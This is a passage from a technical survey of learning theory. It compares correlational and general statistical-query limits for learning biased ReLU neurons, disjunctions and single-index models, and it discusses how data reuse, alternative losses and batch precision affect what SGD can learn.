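If the threshold were much lower, the adversary could raise many more labels with the same total error. If it were much higher, few of the inputs that activate the neuron would remain, because the neuron's output rarely exceeds a few multiples of 1/|b|.

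In general, for sufficiently negative b, the eigenvector w satisfies |⟨w,v⟩| ≥ 1 − O(log α/α). So w only approximates the direction v, and its accuracy depends on the allowed constant factor α.

Thresholding replaces each label y with 1{|y| ≥ 1/|b|}, which is either zero or one. This is not a correlational operation, because it is not linear in y. For binary labels and a known marginal, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones, so every later query can be correlational in the new labels, and the whole gap comes from this one nonlinear operation.

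### From a rough direction to a good neuron

The second stage of Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm improves w by a form of projected gradient descent, which rescales w to length 1 after every step. The update direction is the part of

E[f(x)·y·x·1{⟨w,x⟩ ≥ c}]

that is perpendicular to w, where c is a cutoff slightly below |b| and

f(x) = exp(ρ|b|⟨w,x⟩ − ρ²b²/2).

The weight f(x) has the same effect as moving the center of the Gaussian from the origin to ρ|b|w. With ρ = 0.5 and b = −5, a neuron with weight vector w is active on 0.6% of inputs from the shifted distribution, compared with 0.00003% from the original. This brings the problem closer to the moderate-bias case, where ordinary gradient descent works. The shift helps only if w already points roughly towards v, since otherwise it moves the distribution away from the inputs that activate the best neuron.

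Guo and Vijayaraghavan state that starting with ⟨w,v⟩ ≥ 0.9 is enough, but the proof in their preprint appears to contain a sign error. The algorithm's cutoff is (ρ + λ − λ²ρ)|b| with λ = 0.9, but the proof's noise estimate uses (ρ + λ + λ²ρ)|b|. With the algorithm's cutoff, the bound on the noise grows like e^(0.125b²), while the bound on the neuron's contribution grows only like e^(0.099b²). The argument therefore fails for very negative b unless w starts closer to v.

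Zarifis and colleagues independently proved the constant-factor guarantee without this step, using smoothed gradients and a starting direction that gets closer to v as ε shrinks.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma later showed that neither smoothing nor reweighting is necessary if the starting point is close enough. If the angle θ between w and v satisfies sin(θ/2) ≤ 1/|b|, projected gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss reaches O(OPT). This allows an angle of up to about 39 degrees at b = −3 and 23 degrees at b = −5. Within this limit, at least one in 50 of the inputs that activate v also activate w, which leaves enough signal to outweigh the label errors. The constant factor in the proof is large because it scales with 50².

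They find such a starting point by thresholding the labels and running a robust halfspace learner, much as Zarifis and colleagues do. Their threshold is a small multiple of 1/|b|, and their learner can query the label of any input instead of relying on random examples.

Projected gradient descent on the squared loss uses only correlational queries. Combining it with an efficient correlational method for finding a start within the permitted angle would contradict the lower bound. Correlational queries can therefore refine the direction efficiently from such a start, but they cannot find the start efficiently.

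Because the neuron's bias and the length of its weight vector are unknown, Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm tries a grid of values for both, runs its two stages for each pair, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. The grid can stay small because the zero function is good enough when the bias is below −√(log(1/ε)), up to a constant. The candidates also include the zero function, a linear regression for very positive biases, and the result of gradient descent for moderate ones.

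### How far the lower bound reaches

Like the bounds for the additive target, this bound does not rule out complexity polynomial in d at any fixed ε. The theorem shows that F(ε) grows without limit but does not give a rate, and in the example above t rises only from 2 to 6 while ε falls by a factor of about 10,000.

The zero function is also a fair fit in absolute terms. With a weight vector of length 1 and b = −5, its loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so it meets the target for any larger ε. Guo and Vijayaraghavan prove that the problem is non-trivial only if ε is below about 3Φ(b)/b². These losses scale with the square of the weight vector's length, so at length 1,000 the zero function has a loss of 0.02, which may be worth reducing. The failure therefore matters most when rare inputs have large labels.

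The positive result covers only Gaussian inputs. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that no efficient constant-factor method was known for learning a ReLU with arbitrary bias on more general well-behaved inputs, even if the learner knows the bias.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), correlational lower bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent on the population squared loss with random noise added to each step. They extend to another procedure only if a correlational learner can simulate its updates. Training a larger network with this noisy gradient descent does not help, because the hard labels hide v from every correlational query.

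Guo and Vijayaraghavan go beyond their theorem and call their analysis of the gradient's direction strong evidence that any variant of gradient descent would fail, including variants outside the correlational model. This argument is heuristic because it examines one step at a time and allows the label errors to be the worst possible for the current weights. It does not show that one fixed set of labels misleads every step of a training run. The later result for plain projected gradient descent limits the claim to methods that must find the direction on their own. Even some of those may be exceptions, for example if reusing data effectively transforms the labels.

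## Does the same gap appear for other model classes?

A similar gap appears for disjunctions, which are true when at least one variable from a chosen set is true. If the input distribution is arbitrary and unknown, learners using general statistical queries can agnostically learn disjunctions of n variables with a complexity of about 2^(n^(1/3)), while learners limited to correlational queries need about 2^(n^(1/2)). Complexity here covers the running time, the number of queries and the inverse of the tolerance. The gap for disjunctions occurs with binary labels and disappears once the learner knows the input distribution, whereas the gap for a single neuron comes from real-valued labels and exists even when the learner knows that the inputs are Gaussian.

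### Approximating a disjunction

Disjunctions are easy to learn if one of them produced the labels. The learner starts with all the variables and deletes each one that is true in some example labeled false. This fails in the agnostic setting, because one wrong label can make the learner delete a variable that belongs in the rule.

Until 2025, the fastest known method for agnostically learning disjunctions was L1 polynomial regression. When the input distribution is arbitrary, the polynomial has to be close to the disjunction on every input, which requires a degree of order √n. In 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the fact that a lower degree is enough on inputs with few true variables.

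Suppose at most r variables are true, and let t be the number of true variables in the disjunction. The disjunction is false when t = 0 and true when t is between 1 and r. The Chebyshev polynomial T_d stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and its slope beyond 1 is at least d². With d = 2√r, T_d((r − t)/(r − 1)) is therefore at least 5 at t = 0 and between −1 and 1 for every other t. Dividing it by its value at t = 0 and subtracting the ratio from 1 gives a polynomial that is 0 at t = 0 and within 0.2 of 1 elsewhere. Raising the ratio to the power k before subtracting reduces 0.2 to 0.2ᵏ, so a degree of about √r·log(1/ε) gives an accuracy of ε.

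### Light and heavy inputs

The new algorithm calls an input light if at most r of its variables are true, and heavy otherwise. It only has to do slightly better than guessing, because boosting can then bring the error down to OPT + ε. If the best disjunction f beats guessing by ε, at least one of these statements is true:

- On the light inputs, f predicts the labels better than guessing does. Polynomial regression then finds a useful rule in about n^(√r) steps.
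- On the heavy inputs, true labels clearly outnumber false ones. Always answering "true" there is then good enough.
- f is false on heavy inputs that make up at least a constant multiple of ε of the distribution. The algorithm then draws a heavy input at random and assumes that f is false on it. If so, none of that input's true variables can belong to f, and the algorithm deletes them all and starts again with the rest.

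Each deletion removes more than r variables, so the algorithm makes at most about n/r guesses. They are all correct with probability about ε^(n/r), so it has to repeat the procedure about (1/ε)^(n/r) times. The total cost is roughly

(1/ε)^(n/r) · n^(O(√r)).

A larger r means fewer guesses but a higher degree. The exponents n/r and √r both equal n^(1/3) when r = n^(2/3).

For n = 1,000, this gives r = 100, with 10 guesses and √r = 10. Setting r = 10 would require 100 guesses. Setting r = 1,000 would make every input light, which is ordinary regression with √r ≈ 32. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the running time is 2¹⁰, about a thousand, at r = 100 and 2³², about four billion, at r = 1,000. The actual running times are far higher, since n^(√r) is already 10³⁰ at r = 100.

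### A version that uses only averages

Statistical queries cannot select an individual input, so Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a second algorithm that guesses variables instead. In each round, it guesses either that a particular variable belongs to f and is true in at least an r/n fraction of the remaining inputs, or that no such variable exists.

If the algorithm guesses that a particular variable in f is true in more than a fraction r/n of the remaining inputs, it predicts "true" wherever that variable is true and sets those inputs aside. If it guesses that f has no such variable, it deletes every variable that is true that often, since none of them can belong to f. The remaining inputs then have at most r true variables on average, so at least half of them have at most 2r, and regression can handle those.

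Every correct round handles at least a fraction r/n of the remaining inputs. For n = 1,000 this fraction is 10%, so less than 1% of the inputs are left after 44 correct rounds. A guess is correct with probability at least 1/(2n), and the number of repetitions is again exponential in about n^(1/3).

Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) independently reached the same exponent for conjunctions in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*. Conjunctions become disjunctions when true and false are swapped. A smaller exponent would also make it faster to learn DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. If a DNF formula with s terms generates the labels, some conjunction predicts them better than chance by about 1/s. An agnostic learner for conjunctions can therefore find a rule that beats chance, and boosting can combine such rules into an accurate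 predictor. The fastest known DNF learner, from 2001, also has an exponent of about n^(1/3).

Relaxing the target to α·OPT + ε reduces the exponent to about n^(1/3)/α^(2/3), for α between 32 and √n. With a million variables, the exponent falls from 100 to about 10 at α = 32 and to 1 at α = 1,000. For any fixed α, the exponent still grows with n, so this algorithm does not give an efficient constant-factor guarantee like the one for a neuron with Gaussian inputs.

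### The correlational lower bound

Gollakota, Karmalkar and Klivans had already proved the lower bound for correlational queries in *The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning* (2020). With tolerance τ, a learner needs at least 2^(Ω(√n))·τ² such queries to get within 0.01 of the best disjunction's error.

When true and false are coded as +1 and −1, no polynomial of degree much below √n stays within 1/2 of a disjunction f on every input. By linear-programming duality, there is then a labeling h and a marginal μ under which h is uncorrelated with every polynomial of such low degree but agrees with f on more than 75% of inputs. Gollakota and colleagues hide h on a random half V of the variables, flip the meaning of some variables in V at random, and make all variables outside V independent coin flips. For any query, the mean squared correlation with a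 random member of this family is at most 2^(−Ω(√n)), so the oracle can almost always answer 0.

Each member of the family has its own marginal μ, and the inputs alone reveal V. The disjunction is false on exactly one setting p of the variables in V. Since h is balanced, its correlation with f is at most 2μ(p). That correlation exceeds 1/2, so more than a quarter of the inputs have the setting p. One can choose μ to treat all the variables in V alike. The frequencies of single variables and pairs of variables then reveal V, but a correlational learner cannot query them.

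### Known and unknown marginals

If the marginal is unknown, a correlational learner lacks the label-free part of a general query, which even the simple deletion rule for realizable disjunctions needs. With labels 0 and 1, the rule checks whether a variable is ever true when the label is 0, and

Pr[x_i = 1 and y = 0] = Pr[x_i = 1] − E[y·x_i].

A correlational query returns only the correlation between the label and a function of the input. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz credit Feldman with proving that no efficient algorithm limited to these queries can learn conjunctions to high accuracy under every input distribution, even in the realizable case. Feldman's gap between correlational and general statistical queries for realizable Boolean halfspaces also requires the input distribution to be unknown. Gollakota and colleagues note that being able to sample from the input distribution is enough to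 close such gaps.

For uniform Boolean inputs, as for Gaussian ones, L1 regression is essentially the best statistical-query method for agnostic learning. Disjunctions are much easier under uniform inputs, because a disjunction of k variables is false with probability only 2⁻ᵏ. If ε = 0.1, always answering "true" has error within ε of that of any disjunction of four or more variables, so the learner only has to test disjunctions of up to three variables, allowing negations. For n = 1,000 there are about 1.3 billion of these, and the learner can measure the error of each with one correlational query. In general this takes about n^(log(1/ε)) queries, and Chen and colleagues cite a statistical-query lower bound of the same form.

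Small ReLU networks have a realizable gap even when the learner knows the inputs are Gaussian. For the networks of Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, whose 2k neurons lie in a hidden plane, correlational queries need a tolerance that shrinks like d^(−ck). Thresholding the labels avoids this requirement, as it does for a single neuron. If the network has no biases, its output is at most a constant times the length of the input's projection onto the plane, so large labels occur only where that projection is long. Principal component analysis on those examples therefore finds a direction in the plane, and the power of d in its complexity does not grow with k.

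### Consequences for gradient descent

The lower bound for disjunctions does not directly apply to gradient descent on the squared loss, because the gradient also contains the label-free average E[f_θ(x)·∇f_θ(x)], which depends on the unknown marginal. For a linear model ⟨w,x⟩, this average equals E[x·xᵀ]·w, which combines the same pair frequencies that reveal V in the hard examples. Gradient descent may still fail, because it obtains only the combinations its current weights produce and can use them only to take a gradient step.

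The bound is more relevant to the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), with labels +1 and −1. While the model's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 − E[y·f(x)], so every term in its gradient depends on the labels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent with noisy, rounded gradients fails on this loss for any family in which every query has a tiny mean squared correlation with the labels. The disjunction family has this property, so the result applies to it, although this conclusion appears in neither paper. On some member of the family, the expected hinge loss stays at about 0.75 or more, while the best disjunction has a loss below 0.5. The theorem allows exponentially many steps but requires a step size so small that noise cannot push the outputs outside the range from −1 to 1, where the gradient would again include terms that don't depend on the labels.

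### Training a network under any marginal

Two papers from 2026 build on the n^(1/3) algorithm without lowering its exponent. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) considers m blocks of m² variables each. The label is true if at least one of m hidden conjunctions, one per block, is true. If the labels are roughly balanced, some conjunction is true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. Whenever this conjunction is true, the label is also true, so it beats a coin flip by about 1/(5m). A single conjunction is a misspecified model of the labels, so Patel runs the agnostic learner on each block and boosts the result.

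The computation required has an exponent of about (m²)^(1/3) = m^(2/3), while a linear predictor needs 2^(Ω(m)) fixed features to represent every rule in the class. For m = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponents are 100 and 1,000.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) showed that a trained two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under any marginal, with an exponent of about m^(2/3). The network has a separate group of neurons for each block. Training first takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient entry, and then runs SGD on the output weights with the logistic loss. During the first step, random noise in the biases leaves a few neurons active on only a handful of positive examples. The step makes each of these neurons count the literals (variables or their negations) that are true in a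 new input but were false in all the examples that activated it. The output layer combines these counts to select light inputs and approximate the polynomial on them.

This running time is below the correlational lower bound of 2^(Ω(m)) that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved for rules of the same form, with blocks larger by a constant factor. Barzilai compares the network only with fixed features, but the result implies that correlational bounds for unknown marginals do not limit all gradient-based training. However, the labels are realizable, and the first step responds to small groups of individual examples, which a population average cannot do. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD can achieve a similar result without added noise.

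*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that if gradient-based learning works under every marginal, it reduces on average to fitting a linear combination of random features. This is consistent with Barzilai's result, which concerns the number of features needed to represent every rule in the class exactly, because the average-case measure can be far smaller than that number.

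## Can reused data or a different loss lift the limit?

Reusing data or changing the loss can lift the limit on correlational methods, at least when the labels depend on one hidden direction and contain only benign noise. Either change makes the gradient step depend on a nonlinear function of the label, which is impossible with correlational queries. For some targets, this reduces the number of examples needed from a high power of the input dimension d to roughly d. This line of work has no comparable result for a heavily biased neuron with arbitrary labels.

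### Information and generative exponents

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are y = g(⟨v,x⟩), where v is an unknown unit vector. The *information exponent* of g is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the Hermite coefficient E[g(z)·h_k(z)] is nonzero. It determines how hard v is to find with correlational queries. If the exponent p is at least 3, an efficient correlational learner needs about d^(p/2) examples, and one-pass SGD needs about d^(p−1).

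Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced a second number, the *generative exponent*, in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. It is the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by applying a function T to the label. They proved that if this number is k, an efficient statistical-query method needs about d^(k/2) examples, or about d if k is 1 or 2, and they gave an algorithm that matches the bound. With unlimited computing time, about d examples are always enough, so when k exceeds 2, the extra examples are needed only to make the computation efficient.

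The third Hermite polynomial, g(z) = z³ − 3z, has an information exponent of 3 because it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Squaring the label brings in a term of degree 2 but none of degree 1, because the square is an even function. Cubing it brings in a term of degree 1:

E[g(z)³·z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Because E[y³·x] = 324v, a learner that cubes the labels can recover the hidden direction v from d averages. The generative exponent is therefore 1.

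Thresholding the labels also works. Since y − 2 = (z + 1)²(z − 2), the label exceeds 2 exactly when z does. Replacing each label with 1 if y > 2 and 0 otherwise turns the problem into learning a halfspace, and E[1{y > 2}·x] = 0.054v. Guo and Vijayaraghavan's thresholded PCA is an explicit label transformation of this kind.

The fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, has an information exponent of 4 and a generative exponent of 2. Because it is even, every function of it is also even and has no term of degree 1. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?*, the generative exponent of a polynomial is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even. Other functions can be harder, such as z²·exp(−z²), for which both exponents are 4. Nearly every label value of this function comes from two magnitudes of z,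 one below 1 and one above, which balance so that the average of z² given the label is always 1. No transformation of the label can therefore produce a term of degree 2.

### Two gradient steps on the same example

One-pass SGD is slow on the third Hermite polynomial because it starts with almost no signal. Let the weight vector w have length 1 and overlap m = ⟨w,v⟩ with the hidden direction v. At a random start in d dimensions, m is about 1/√d. Ignoring constants, a step of size γ raises m by γm² on average. The same step adds a mostly random vector of length γ√d, and rescaling w to length 1 afterwards shrinks m by about γ²dm. For the increase to exceed the shrinkage at the start, γ must be below about d^(−3/2). At that step size, m takes about d² steps to become large, which requires about d² examples because each step uses a new one.

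A second step on the same example behaves differently. Take one neuron σ(⟨w,x⟩) whose output is still small. Up to a constant factor, a gradient step on the squared loss adds η·y·σ′(⟨w,x⟩)·x to the weights. On the same input, the neuron's argument is now

⟨w,x⟩ + η‖x‖²·y·σ′(⟨w,x⟩).

For Gaussian inputs, ‖x‖² is close to d. If η = c/d, the argument has moved by about c·y·σ′(⟨w,x⟩), and the second step adds

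η·y·σ′(⟨w,x⟩ + c·y·σ′(⟨w,x⟩))·x.

The label now appears both inside σ′ and in front of it. The loss is unchanged, but the update is no longer linear in y, so it is not a correlational query.

For example, let σ(u) = u + u³/3, so that σ′(u) = 1 + u², and start from zero weights. With labels from the third Hermite polynomial, the first step adds ηyx, which averages to zero. The second step, on the same example, adds η(y + c²y³)x, which averages to 324c²η·v. If the second step used a fresh example x′ instead, the shift in the neuron's argument would depend on ⟨x,x′⟩, which is only about √d in size, and would not depend on the new label. The average movement towards v would be smaller by a factor of about d².

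### Sample sizes with and without reuse

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, analyzed full gradient descent on a single batch whose size is a fixed multiple of d. After the first step, the weights may have no measurable overlap with v, but the neuron's argument on each training example has shifted by an amount that depends on that example's label. The second step converts this "hidden progress", as they call it, into measurable overlap.

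In their simulations with d = 5,000, a batch of 15,000 examples and one ReLU neuron, two steps on the same batch found the direction of the third Hermite polynomial, while gradient descent with a fresh batch at every step did not. Both methods failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial. Their theorem explains the difference by showing that, for suitable activations, two steps find every direction that has a linear correlation with some polynomial in the label. If no analytic function of the label has a linear correlation with any hidden direction, no fixed number of steps with a batch of this size finds any of those directions.

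*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network reaches a low error when the number of steps is allowed to grow with d. The algorithm uses each batch for two steps, then draws a fresh one. Expanding the second step in powers of c gives terms with successive powers of the label y. The paper shows that, for every polynomial target, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2. The neurons have random polynomial activations so that a reasonable share of them pick up this power with the right sign. After each pair of steps, the weights move only part of the way to their new values, because otherwise the error from rescaling them could exceed the signal. Once some neurons point along v, the algorithm trains the output layer to fit the unknown function g.

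The table compares the sample sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | One-pass SGD | Correlational lower bound | SGD with reuse | Lower bound for all statistical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d³ | d² |

For d = 1,000, reusing data cuts the requirement for the third Hermite polynomial from about a million examples to about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The constant can be large, since it grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on this target. With repeated steps on one batch, the network reached a low test error using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD did not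 find the target's direction even with far more data.

Both papers refute a 2023 conjecture that reusing data could not reduce the required sample size below d^(p/2). This is the correlational lower bound, so under the conjecture, SGD on the squared loss would effectively remain in the correlational class even with reused data.

Lee and colleagues' version of data reuse still falls short of the best statistical-query methods when the generative exponent is above 2, as the last row shows. Chen and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, with a gradient method that transforms the labels and averages the gradient over many random perturbations of the weights. The averaging cancels much of the noise but keeps the signal. In experiments on z²·exp(−z²) with 37 to 122 input dimensions, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. Using the method requires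 knowing the generative exponent in advance, because the choice of activation depends on it.

### The step size

Reuse helps only if the first of the two steps is large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the sample size depends on c = ηd. For the third Hermite polynomial and a suitable activation it is roughly

min(d², d/c²), for c ≤ 1.

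The squared label enters the update with a coefficient proportional to c, so the ordinary correlational term dominates when c is small. For d = 10,000, the formula gives about 10,000 examples at c = 1, a million at c = 0.1, and 100 million at c = 0.01. One-pass SGD also requires 100 million, and reducing c further does not increase the number.

This may explain a puzzle about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow on a training set constantly reuses every example, but according to Tsiolis and colleagues, the best known upper bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow to benefit from reuse as their large steps do, but their theorem does not cover it.

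Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to leave the correlational class without taking two steps on the same weights. Their *alternating SGD* uses each example first to update the output layer and then to update the hidden layer. For a network a·σ(⟨w,x⟩), the first update changes a to a + ηyσ(⟨w,x⟩). The hidden-layer update is proportional to y times this new value, so it contains y². In ordinary training, both updates use the old weights, so this term does not arise within a step. For the third Hermite polynomial, alternating SGD needs about d examples if η is close to 1, and about d² if η is at or below 1/√d. In a simulation with d = 50, the number of examples needed followed the same pattern, staying flat at small η and then falling in proportion to 1/η².

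### A different loss in one pass

A learner can also transform the label by changing the loss, without reusing any data. For a loss ℓ and a model f, the gradient on one example is ℓ′(f(x), y)·∇f(x), where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. The squared loss has ℓ′ = 2(f(x) − y), which is linear in the label. The absolute loss |f(x) − y| has ℓ′ = 1 if the label is below the prediction and −1 if it is above, so its gradient applies a threshold to the label. With labels from the third Hermite polynomial and a prediction of zero, E[sign(y)·x] = −0.44v, where v is the hidden direction. The first gradient step on the absolute loss can therefore reveal v up to sign.

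Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, turned this idea into a general theory. A *differentiable learning query* asks for the average derivative of a chosen loss with respect to one parameter of any model, up to a tolerance. They apply it to labels that depend on a few unknown coordinates out of d, when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs and the coordinates are independent. One of their examples has random signs as inputs and the label

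y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄,

where the learner does not know which four coordinates are involved. The average of y·x₁ is zero, and so is the average of y times any product of two coordinates. A learner with the squared loss must find three coordinates at once, which takes about d³ queries. The average of sign(y)·x₁, on the other hand, is −1/8, so a learner with the absolute loss can test one coordinate at a time and needs about d queries.

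Joshi and colleagues prove that the squared loss is exactly as powerful as correlational queries for these problems, while the absolute loss and the hinge loss are as powerful as all statistical queries. Some losses are worse than the squared loss for some targets. With binary labels and a known marginal, correlational queries are equivalent to general statistical queries, so no loss beats the squared loss.

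These queries are more flexible than training, because the learner can ask for the gradient of any model at any time. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained two-layer networks with one-pass SGD on a version of the example above with random coefficients, using 100, 300 and 500 input coordinates. With the absolute loss, the number of steps grew in proportion to d. With the squared loss, training stayed stuck near its starting point for a time that grew faster than d. They also proved that a layer-by-layer version of SGD needs only about d examples when it can find the coordinates one at a time, but the theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes the absolute loss.

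Reusing data is closely related to changing the loss. Joshi and colleagues point out that two steps on the same batch are roughly equivalent to one step on a modified, non-quadratic loss. They expect multi-pass training to stay within the limits on general statistical queries, at least for ordinary models.

Under misspecification, changing the loss can also change which function is best. If the label at some input is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the best prediction is 0.1 under the squared loss and 0 under the absolute loss. A learner judged by its squared loss can use another loss to find the direction, but must then fit the function with the squared loss.

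### Several hidden directions

When the label depends on several hidden directions, reusing data helps find some of them. One example is the label y = z₁ + z₂³ − 3z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the input's coordinates along two unknown perpendicular directions. One-pass SGD finds the first direction quickly because y is correlated with z₁, but it finds the second slowly. The average of y³·z₂ is nonzero (it equals 324), so the theorem of Dandi and colleagues implies that two steps on the same batch find both directions.

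Symmetry can make this impossible. If y = z₁z₂z₃, flipping the signs of z₁ and z₂ together leaves the label unchanged, so the average of T(y)·z₁ is zero for every transformation T. Similarly, σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) stays the same when z₁ and z₂ are swapped, so a few steps on one batch can find the direction of z₁ + z₂ but not that of z₁ − z₂. Dandi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

Label transformations also help much less when the number of hidden directions grows with d. *Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies labels that are a sum of M polynomials, each in its own nearly perpendicular direction. For a fixed number of directions, known statistical-query methods need only about d examples. If M grows as a power of d, the lower bound for all statistical-query methods is a power of M·d, and suitable polynomials make the exponent as large as desired.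 One-pass SGD on a two-layer network learns many such sums from about M·d^(p−1) examples, where p is the information exponent of each polynomial.

The difficulty also depends on the input distribution. Suppose y = x₁x₂x₃ and every coordinate is a random sign with mean 0.2 instead of 0. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ then has a covariance with y of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, while the other coordinates have zero covariance with y. Correlational queries can therefore find the three coordinates one by one. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that a random bias has this effect for most functions of a few signs, and that a two-layer network then learns them in time proportional to d.

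### The heavily biased neuron with arbitrary labels

None of these works on reuse or alternative losses analyzes a ReLU with a very negative bias and arbitrary labels, the case in which Guo and Vijayaraghavan proved that correlational methods fail. Lee and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean that the network's activations differ from the target function, which a wide enough network can still represent. Damian and colleagues come closer to the agnostic setting, since they allow any label noise whose distribution depends on the input only through ⟨v,x⟩, but agnostic label errors can also depend on every other direction.

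Reusing data may help. The hard labels in Guo and Vijayaraghavan's lower bound are noiseless and depend on a single direction v. For a bias of b = −3, the construction removes the Hermite terms of degrees 0 to 2, so the information exponent is 3. Squaring the labels restores a degree-1 term, with E[y²·x] ≈ 0.0007v. The lower bound therefore does not rule out a method that can square its labels.

Squaring the labels also fixes the one-dimensional example, in which a small constant error on the negative inputs reverses the sign of E[xy]. At b = −5, the neuron contributes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to E[xy²] and the error only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 3,500 times less. Squaring makes the error's effect on the correlation quadratic in the size of the error, like its effect on the loss.

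Reusing data, however, only adds a squared-label term to the update, which still contains the misleading linear term. At b = −5, the squared term would need a coefficient about 30 times as large as the linear term's to correct the sign. Lee and colleagues keep c small, which makes the higher powers weaker than the linear term. This is harmless in their setting because the linear term has almost no effect at the start of training and does not point in a wrong direction.

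Averages of higher powers of the label are also sensitive to rare, large errors. An error of size r on a fraction q of the inputs adds about qr² to the loss, but it can change an average of y³ by about qr³. An adversary can make this change arbitrarily large at the same loss by making the errors rarer and larger. A threshold avoids the problem because it counts every large label equally. The absolute loss applies such a threshold, but Joshi and colleagues assume that labels depend only on the relevant coordinates, apart from independent noise.

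Reusing data or changing the loss would not make the stricter target OPT + ε efficiently achievable if training stays within the statistical-query model, because the lower bounds for that target already hold for algorithms that can transform the label in any way.

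## Do the limits describe the training that people run?

Statistical-query bounds predict fairly well how ordinary networks behave when trained on parities with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). But no theorem guarantees that these bounds hold for SGD, and it can beat them on specially built networks.

The mismatch comes from the errors in the gradient. A lower-bound proof lets the oracle return a gradient with any error within the tolerance, including one that removes exactly the information the learner needs. In SGD, the error is the difference between the gradient on a few random examples and the population gradient. It averages to zero and contains information about those examples. For a single neuron, the gradient on one example is a multiple of the input x, so a step on that example adds a multiple of x to the weights.

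### Networks on which SGD can imitate any learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can match any polynomial-time algorithm that learns a family of targets from random examples. For each such algorithm, there is a network of polynomial size on which SGD reaches nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The network's starting weights depend on the algorithm but not on which target produced the labels. SGD stores examples in some of the weights, and other parts of the network process them. For noise-free parities, SGD on such a network in effect carries out Gaussian elimination.

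Gradient descent on the population loss cannot learn parities on n bits, for large n, if each step contains a little random noise. It fails on every network of polynomial size, even with nearly 2^(n/10) steps and a noise variance of only 2^(−n/10). Averaging the gradient over all the examples leaves it only slightly dependent on the target, and the noise hides that dependence. SGD can learn parities on a specially constructed network, where it tolerates much larger errors, of about 1/(n²t) per weight for t examples. A proof that SGD fails on parities therefore has to restrict the network.

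### Batch size and precision

In practice, training averages the gradient over a batch of b examples and computes it with limited precision. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how these two choices affect what SGD can learn. They limit each entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. For T steps, p parameters and a small allowed increase δ in the loss, they proved two results:

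- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses random examples.
- If bρ² > C·log(Tp/δ), for some constant C, SGD on any network is no more powerful than a statistical-query algorithm with tolerance ρ/8.

In a batch of b examples, one example changes the average by roughly 1/b, so rounding finer than 1/b leaves each example's effect detectable. The random error of a batch average is about 1/√b, and if the rounding is much coarser than that, the batch average provides no more information than the population average would.

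The gap between the two conditions is wide. For ρ = 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, SGD can imitate any learner with batches of fewer than 512 examples. With the same ρ, a million parameters, a million steps, δ = 0.01 and C = 1, the statistical-query limit applies only to batches of more than about 540 million. The theorems do not establish what SGD can do with batch sizes in between.

The proof of the first result uses *mini-batch statistical queries*, which ask for the averages of several functions over the same b random examples. Suppose that b = 100, that all inputs and labels consist of bits, and that the replies are accurate to within 1/200. The learner can then round each reply to the nearest hundredth and get an exact count. It extracts one complete example as follows:

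1. It counts the examples in a batch that have the label 1. If there are 40, it chooses the label 1 with probability 0.4 and the label 0 otherwise.
2. It draws a new batch and looks only at the examples with the chosen label. It picks the first input bit in the same way, then continues with further bits and new batches.
3. Once exactly one example in a batch matches all the bits chosen so far, the learner can read off the rest of that example. For each remaining bit, it asks what share of the whole batch matches the chosen bits and also has a 1 in that position. The answer is 1/100 if the matching example has a 1 there and 0 if it does not.

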